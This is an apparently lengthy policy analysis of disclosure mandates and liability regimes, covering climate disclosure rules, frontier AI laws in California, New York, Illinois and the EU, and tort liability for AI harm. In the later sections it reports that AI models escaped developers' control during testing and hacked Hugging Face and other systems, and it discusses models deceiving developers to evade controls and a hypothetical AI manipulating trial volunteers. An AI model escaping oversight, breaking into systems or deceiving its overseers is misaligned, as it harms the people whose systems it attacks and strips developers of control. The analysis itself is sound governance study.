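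The SEC now argues that Congress allowed it to add only disclosures of the kind already listed in the securities laws, and that investors who want more can ask companies for it. It also says disclosure should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Washington Examiner, *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules*, 2026). In 1973, Commissioner Sommer counted that effect among disclosure's benefits. Public pension managers opposed the repeal and said the information isn't always available otherwise (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The general rules still require companies to disclose material climate risks.

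California passed two corporate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 covers companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that do business in the state, wherever they are based. They must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and Scope 3 emissions starting in 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report on their climate-related financial risk every two years. Business groups sued, arguing mainly that the laws compel speech.

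On 9 November 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead, but held that the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The first reports were due the next day. California had postponed that deadline from August because its regulation wasn't ready. The regulation took effect on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The ruling determines only what the state may enforce while the case continues. If the final decision is the same, a dairy company will have to report emissions from its own boilers but not from the farms that supply its milk.

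### The European Union: from reports to duties and back

The EU's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting covered about 11,700 companies, mainly listed firms, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. They had to describe their environmental and social policies, but could choose their own format, and nobody had to check the contents. The European Commission concluded that the reports were hard to compare and often left out what investors needed. The EU responded with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which extended the requirement to about 50,000 companies and added common standards with more than a thousand data points and an outside check of the reports.

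In 2024 the EU added substantive duties. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required very large companies to look for serious harm to people or the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or end it. They also had to adopt and carry out a plan for cutting their emissions. A rule common to all member states let victims claim damages from a company that intentionally or negligently failed in its duties. For example, a clothing company that ignored cracks in a supplier's factory might have to compensate workers hurt when the building collapsed.

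Reports played only a small part in the move to due-diligence laws. The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, and helped bring about a French due-diligence law in 2017. Germany followed in 2021, and an EU-wide law then appealed to companies that did not want a different rule in each country.

The EU began to cut back these rules before most of them had applied to anyone. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called the sustainability rules a burden in a 2024 report on Europe's weak growth. Qatar threatened to stop selling gas to Europe over the fines. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken both directives in a package called the Omnibus, and in April the EU postponed the next deadlines. The final version of the package became law in February 2026.

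| | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that must report | About 50,000: all large companies and most listed ones | Roughly 5,000, with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
| Firms with due-diligence duties | About 6,900, including 900 from outside the EU | Roughly 1,500, with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Start of due diligence | In stages from 2027 | July 2029 |
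| Climate plan | Compulsory | Dropped |
| Civil liability | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Highest fine | A ceiling of at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent |

The figures for firms still covered are estimates, but the EU now requires sustainability reports from fewer companies than it did under the 2014 directive. Each of those companies has to report far more. The French law remains in force, so people harmed by a French company's neglect can still use it.

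### Who could undo the rules, and who would miss them

The reversals share a political cause, the turn against climate policy after the 2024 elections, which may explain more than any feature of the laws. But not every rule was reversed. In most cases, the body that made a rule could also repeal it. The SEC needed only a new majority of commissioners, and the EPA could repeal its own standards through the usual procedure. The federal government could not repeal California's laws so easily, and opponents there had to persuade voters, legislators or judges.

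The rules that fell most easily also had few people who already depended on them. No company had filed reports under the SEC's rule, and investors had only one year of reports under the EU's 2022 directive, from the first group of companies. The EPA's reporting programme had fifteen years of data, and its defenders included companies that had to file. This support did not extend to limits on emissions. The companies that defended the reporting programme had no reason to defend carbon limits on power plants, because nobody needs those limits to export gas. California's cap had more protection because firms owned allowances that would be worthless without it.

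| Question | California's cap | EPA | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did reporting begin? | 2009, for 2008 emissions | 2011, for 2010 emissions. Power plants measured carbon dioxide earlier | 2018, under the 2014 directive |
| When did the first binding duty come? | 2013 | 2010 for cars, 2015 for power plants | Due diligence in 2024, not yet applied. A separate carbon cap dates from 2005 |
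| What event prompted it? | None. The 2006 law had set the target | The 2007 Supreme Court ruling | Rana Plaza, then national laws |
| Did the reports contribute? | Yes, to the design of the cap | Little for power plants, strongly for the methane charge | Weakly |
| Could victims sue? | Not under the 2006 law. Claims under other state laws await the Supreme Court | Not under federal common law since 2011 | Only under national law, since the Omnibus |
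| Did the duty last? | Yes, with an extension to 2045 | Mostly not. Courts or the EPA removed most limits, and Congress postponed the methane charge | Cut by about three-quarters before it applied |

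## State and European frontier AI laws, 2023 to 2026

American rules for frontier AI began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test their models before release, include outsiders in the testing and publish what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies made similar commitments in September. No law set a penalty for breaking them.

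That October President Biden added a disclosure mandate through Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 1,000 times lower. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

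The government never published the reports, so few people outside it relied on them, and nobody can say whether they would have led to a substantive duty. State legislators adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for their own bills, so the threshold outlasted the order.

The voluntary promises stayed in place, but companies kept them unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August.

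### SB 1047 and the veto

California had meanwhile tried to start with substantive duties. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, a developer had to:

1. protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety plan before training it;
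2. test before release whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
3. hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
4. report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The first version would also have let the Attorney General sue a developer for careless practices before anyone was hurt. Anthropic objected in July 2024 that the state should deter disasters by holding companies responsible for them, and should use the quality of a company's safety plan as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care. Legislators moved a long way towards this position. The final bill penalized violations of the safety rules only if they had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of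 the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill's supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pointed out that it applied only to a handful of rich companies, most of which had already promised to do much of what it required. OpenAI answered that such rules were a matter for Congress. Meta and many academics worried that developers could stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if they might be liable for what strangers did with them. Other critics thought the law should regulate dangerous uses of AI and not the general technology, much as safety law covers power saws and not electric motors.

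Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a model's cost and size are poor guides to its danger, since a small specialised model might do as much harm, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection to using cost and size cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold. The main difference was that the later law required much less.

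### The turn to transparency

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to propose something better. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Its guiding phrase was "trust but verify", meaning that companies would choose their own safety practices, and the government and outsiders would check the companies' claims about those practices.

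Critics objected that the California Report hardly discussed liability. The omission is odd because the report used the tobacco industry as a warning about companies that hide what they know, and lawsuits rather than reporting laws exposed that industry's hidden documents.

Politics explains the omission better than theory does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the new emphasis on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, and notes that three state bills of 2025 all dropped some of that bill's most disputed parts, such as liability for developers. Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a shorter bill on whistleblowers and public computing. He rebuilt it in July around the experts' advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators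 removed the requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames industry lobbying for weakening the bill, though Anthropic had endorsed it.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly one year after vetoing its predecessor. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 makes a developer do

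Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are above the law's thresholds, so all of its duties apply. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires the company to take these steps.

The company must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident). The framework covers the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company will escape its oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

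By the day it releases a new model, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

**Internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

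The company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The company may not punish or silence employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

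**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only the larger companies, so a smaller developer that hides an incident risks no fine under it.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and comply with it, which goes slightly beyond a disclosure mandate. The state can fine a company for breaking the rules it wrote for itself. But the law sets no standard for what the framework contains, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. If one company promises a two-week outside test for biological risks before each release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate", only the first has given the state something to enforce. Companies that make specific promises therefore take on more legal risk than companies that make vague ones, though readers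 who notice the vagueness can embarrass a company for it.

The whistleblower rules are also narrower than they look. An engineer who runs the company's servers and notices a danger is probably not a "covered employee". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who are not covered when they report a violation of the law, but that does not help much when the danger breaks no law.

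Unlike the cigarette label law of 1969, SB 53 does not limit existing legal remedies, and its duties add to those in other laws. An injured person could therefore, in principle, sue and use a company's published framework as evidence of what the company knew. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published safety reports.

### New York and Illinois

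New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, passed in early 2026, removed the ban on dangerous releases, replaced most of the text with wording close to SB 53's, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. The law takes effect in January 2027.

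Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, most of which also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in large part on the California and New York laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the important addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither state requires. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As in the other two states, private citizens cannot sue to enforce the act.

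| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audits | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
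| New York RAISE as passed (2025) | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training computation | 72 hours | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE as amended (2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers, largely on the California and New York model | Reports of serious incidents from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
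| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for large developers. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $40 million by skipping tests it had promised. Even if California were certain to fine it $1 million for the violation, the fine alone would not stop it. The European maximum would be $600 million, so even a one in ten chance of paying it would outweigh the saving. The developer may still run the tests to protect its reputation or to avoid giving evidence to a future plaintiff.

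### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act required more than disclosure from the start. Since 2 August 2025, every developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to break their safeguards. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

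The Act doesn't explain how much testing is enough. The Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that fills in the details. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to:

- write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office;
- decide in advance which risks it would find unacceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within those limits;
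- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
- report incidents within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office that it meets its legal duties in some other adequate way. The Code's rule about unacceptable risk resembles the ban on dangerous releases that New York removed, except that under the Code each company sets its own limits.

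For the first year the EU's AI Office could ask questions but not impose fines. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, examine models directly, fine developers, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can therefore act on what developers disclose. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but cannot order a test or stop a release. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute has suggested that California regulators could use the disclosures to order further tests or safeguards, but they would need another law to do so.

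These differences have less effect on what companies write down than on what happens afterwards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite federal opposition to state rules, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A large company can probably write one document that satisfies several governments.

### What the reports have shown so far

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators covering matters such as training data, computing, testing and use. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test, but companies do not seem to have been growing more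 open on their own.

The large American developers published frameworks for SB 53 around the time it took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to prevent the model from working against its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The dispute shows that an outsider can use a framework to make a specific accusation, and that a company can defend itself by citing its own unclear drafting.

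In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to work roughly this way. It complained that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, which left the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

In the most serious known incident, in the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other systems. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta in The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

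Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Under the law, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen is a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A break-in that hurts nobody would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage to qualify. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

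In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). As for SB 53, he said in December that his office was monitoring compliance.

Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised totals from January 2027. So far, the public has learned far more about companies losing control of models from one company's admissions than from reports under the law.

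### Are the audits and the new bills ratchets?

Illinois added a substantive duty, an audit, to a transparency law within ten months of SB 53's signing. This is weak evidence that disclosure leads to stricter rules, because Illinois legislators had no incident totals and another state had collected the few reports that existed. The audit had also been in SB 1047 and in a draft of SB 53 before any of those reports existed.

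SB 53 may still have helped in the way the standard interest rate helped Congress regulate costly mortgages. The California law supplied definitions and a document that developers had to follow, which gave auditors something to check. The audits' value will depend on that document, because they can more easily catch a company that breaks its promises than one that made none. An accountant testing a company's controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works from detailed outside standards, whereas an AI auditor checking a company against its own vague framework may have little to test.

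California has a more plausible ratchet, but it consists of bills that have only just begun to move through the legislature. On 7 December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The San Francisco Focal reports that it would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, which would have to:

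- publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety and more capable models, and have independent evaluators check them;
- keep the share of computing they spend on self-improving AI under a cap;
- wait before using a new model internally to train others.

The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. It could also intervene if progress threatened security or a developer's control of its models, for example by requiring the developer to use a set share of its computing to reduce risk, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The bill combines reporting with limits, as California's climate law did, where officials had to measure emissions before they could cap them.

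Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI, along with continuous oversight by outside evaluators. The Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to the development stage (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also lists safety standards and emergency shutdown plans among the proposals.

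The evidence that these bills grew out of SB 53's reports is weak. Bonta linked Becker's bill to the OpenAI lawsuit, and the incidents behind that suit largely fell outside the reporting law. The bill is more clearly connected to the officials who receive the reports. Bonta, who enforces SB 53 as Attorney General and receives whistleblower reports, is sponsoring it, and the office that receives incident reports would gain the power to act on them. Similarly, in 1977 the SEC helped turn companies' admissions of bribery into binding rules. By then, however, hundreds of companies had made such admissions, while the case for Becker's bill depends heavily on one company. If the bill passes, it will be a ratchet resulting more from the body that received the reports than from the reports themselves.

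California has also started to build the auditing profession that new audit duties would require. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations that will assess AI models from January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Legislators passed a companion bill for a registry of AI auditors. In share offerings and land sales, firms began using private inspectors because they feared liability. California is instead creating the inspectors first, and developers do not yet have a legal duty to hire them.

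SB 53 includes only a modest provision for updates. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This helps if cheap models become dangerous or computing thresholds go out of date. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that failed in the summer of 2026.

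### Will transparency be the ceiling?

Some supporters of stricter rules fear that a transparency law will become the most that developers have to accept. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique of disclosure supports this fear, and companies can argue that any further rule would make state laws inconsistent. The worry is greater if Congress copies SB 53 and preempts stricter state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as a federal standard, and quoted Newsom's own verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

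New York offers the best evidence that a first law can hold back stronger ones. Its legislature had passed a bar on dangerous releases, but the governor wanted the state to match California, so New York weakened its law to the level of one that California had meant as a first step. The Illinois audits are evidence to the contrary. The California bills may be too, but they have not yet passed, and their sponsors face the industry that defeated SB 1047.

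AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as "the right starting point", because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow and because the laws hold developers to safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, makes a similar case but does not treat the law as sufficient. It argues for collecting evidence first, since governments may lock in bad rules by acting too soon or leave the public exposed by waiting. It recommends that California strengthen outside assessment, get fuller information on serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

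AEI's argument is strongest for technical questions, such as which tests to run or how to measure a model's ability to help with a weapon. A detailed 2023 rule on those would already be out of date. The argument is weaker as a reason to leave out other duties, such as reporting a break-in that injured nobody. Lawmakers could write that duty without predicting the technology, since companies and officials already knew what a computer break-in was.

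## Liability for AI harm, 2022 to 2026

Only officials can enforce the American state laws on frontier AI, so people harmed by a model must rely on tort law, the largely judge-made rules for claiming compensation for injuries. Tort law already applies to AI developers, which appeals to an administration that dislikes new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would be more effective. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, does damage.

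### What an injured person has to prove

Most claims would be for negligence. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes from the test system and damages millions of machines. The owner of one of them would have to show that:

1. the company owed outsiders a duty to take reasonable care;
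2. its containment fell short of that standard;
3. the lapse caused the damage;
4. the damage is of a kind that courts compensate.

The duty is clear here, because everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A shop that only lost sales while its supplier's computers were down would have a weaker claim, because American courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. Causation is often harder to prove than for the worm. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

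Liability is also harder to establish when a developer can blame the person who misused its model. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which may be hard for AI companies to argue because they have publicly warned about misuse for years. But some judges protected gun makers from lawsuits over entirely foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability would be bad policy. States could split over AI in the same way. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse.

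A victim might instead sue under product liability, which covers injuries from defective goods. If a manufacturing error made one unit defective, the maker is strictly liable. If the design itself is defective, courts in most states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have usually not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

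Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping a tiger. Judges consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Training a frontier model is rare and might be very dangerous, but it is also valuable, and judges seldom add new activities to this category. They also tend not to apply the rule to a product once its maker has sold it.

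The incidents of 2026 fit these categories badly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into outsiders' systems during tests, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies. The developers could not blame a customer, because no customer had misused the models. But product liability is poorly suited to a model that its developer is only testing, and negligence law may not cover the cost of investigating and cleaning up after a hack, which may be the hacked company's main loss. The main federal hacking statute requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and a developer that loses control of an agent can argue that nobody did.

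### What courts have decided so far

Most early cases concern what chatbots tell people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Courts have disagreed about whether a general warning about errors protects an AI company from liability. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued OpenAI for libel. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, treating them as Google's own statements and rejecting the defence that users can check for themselves.

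The leading American injury case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that stage that those words were speech, and let most of the claims proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to see AI systems as products. The judge's position was narrower, allowing product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

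Character.AI and Google, which had hired the app's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions of her son, who killed her. Adams was not the user and had not agreed to any terms, so hers is one of the first cases about a bystander.

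While lawsuits against them were pending, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. The lawsuits probably contributed, but a Senate hearing, a federal inquiry and much bad publicity came in the same months.

### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a car crash a negligence court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. It would likewise ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all. During the fight over SB 1047, Anthropic suggested tying liability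 to best practices. Weil replied that the best known practices may not be good enough, in which case the right precaution is to wait. The rule he wants would give developers a reason to consider waiting.

Strict liability cannot deter a disaster that costs more than the firm and its insurers can pay, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries, and punitive damages would account for the larger disaster that a more capable system might have caused through the same kind of deceit.

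The scheme depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a catastrophe would cost C, there are N near misses for every catastrophe, and the most a firm and its insurers can pay in one case is I. The charge for each near miss must then be C/N, which a court can collect only if it is no more than I. The scheme can therefore cover a catastrophe costing at most N × I. If I is $10 billion, the scheme could cover up to $10 trillion of harm with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with ten. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may have to approve models before release.

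The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A $10 billion charge added to $1 million in damages for the trial patients would exceed the first guideline about a thousandfold, and it would be based on injuries to people outside the case that never happened. Courts would also have to estimate C and N, which nobody can do with any confidence.

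The 2026 break-ins support Weil's belief that dangerous behaviour will show up first in small incidents. But the public knows about many of them because developers disclosed them, and a developer that expected to pay $10 billion for each disclosure would have good reason to keep quiet.

### The case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, makes that objection to liability in general. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to find those risks. A developer's own test results may later prove that it knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants officials or neutral experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

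Within tort law, he prefers negligence to strict liability because a developer cannot charge for all the good its model does. Suppose a model earns its developer $30 million a year and brings other people $100 million in benefits they don't pay for, while misuse that no reasonable safeguard would stop causes $50 million of harm. Society gains $80 million from the model, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million and withdraw it. Under negligence, a careful developer would keep it on the market. Weil's reply to the worry about innovation is that customers will pay higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks. That is plausible for benefits the customers receive, but not for the $100 million in the example, which goes to people who don't pay.

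The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a one-page case for its model strict liability bill that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail for no apparent reason, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part was to blame. Similarly, if a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could go before a jury without further proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan would also let victims claim for financial and emotional harm in such cases, which could help a hacked company.

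Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a "subsidiary" role. They would choose administrative rules over lawsuits if they could have only one, but they want both. A court can judge conduct that no regulator foresaw, and an industry finds it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one agency. But lawsuits take years, most settle without setting a precedent, as Garcia's did, and some harms, such as election interference, have no obvious plaintiff.

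Other scholars would apply different liability rules to different harms. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect no single rule to work for every use of AI. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI systems, regardless of fault.

### Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, doubts that broad liability makes anyone much safer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the expansion of American tort law in the mid-twentieth century drove vaccine makers out of the market, made insurance hard to get and made compensation a matter of luck. Its history is one-sided, since falling interest rates also helped cause the insurance shortage of the 1980s, but its claim that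 plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money is hard to deny.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball proposes an alternative in which the parties to a transaction divide the risk by contract. AI systems would negotiate the terms, so a florist might get generous cover from its AI supplier and a hospital much less. In return, the supplier would gain protection from tort claims. The weakness is that bystanders are not party to these contracts. Ball suggests that contracts could include payments to them, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to a stranger who can no longer sue. Ball also concedes that contracts would not handle catastrophes, and proposes either collective insurance or a regulator whose approval limits a developer's liability.

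Ball's later position is closer to the others. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* would protect developers from liability for what users do with their models, but not for the developers' own misconduct. It argues that xAI should pay if a model it was testing escaped and started defrauding people. Ball's draft federal transparency statute would also leave state common law in place.

| Position | A careful developer's model hurts a bystander | A catastrophe too costly to pay for | Main weakness |
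|---|---|---|---|
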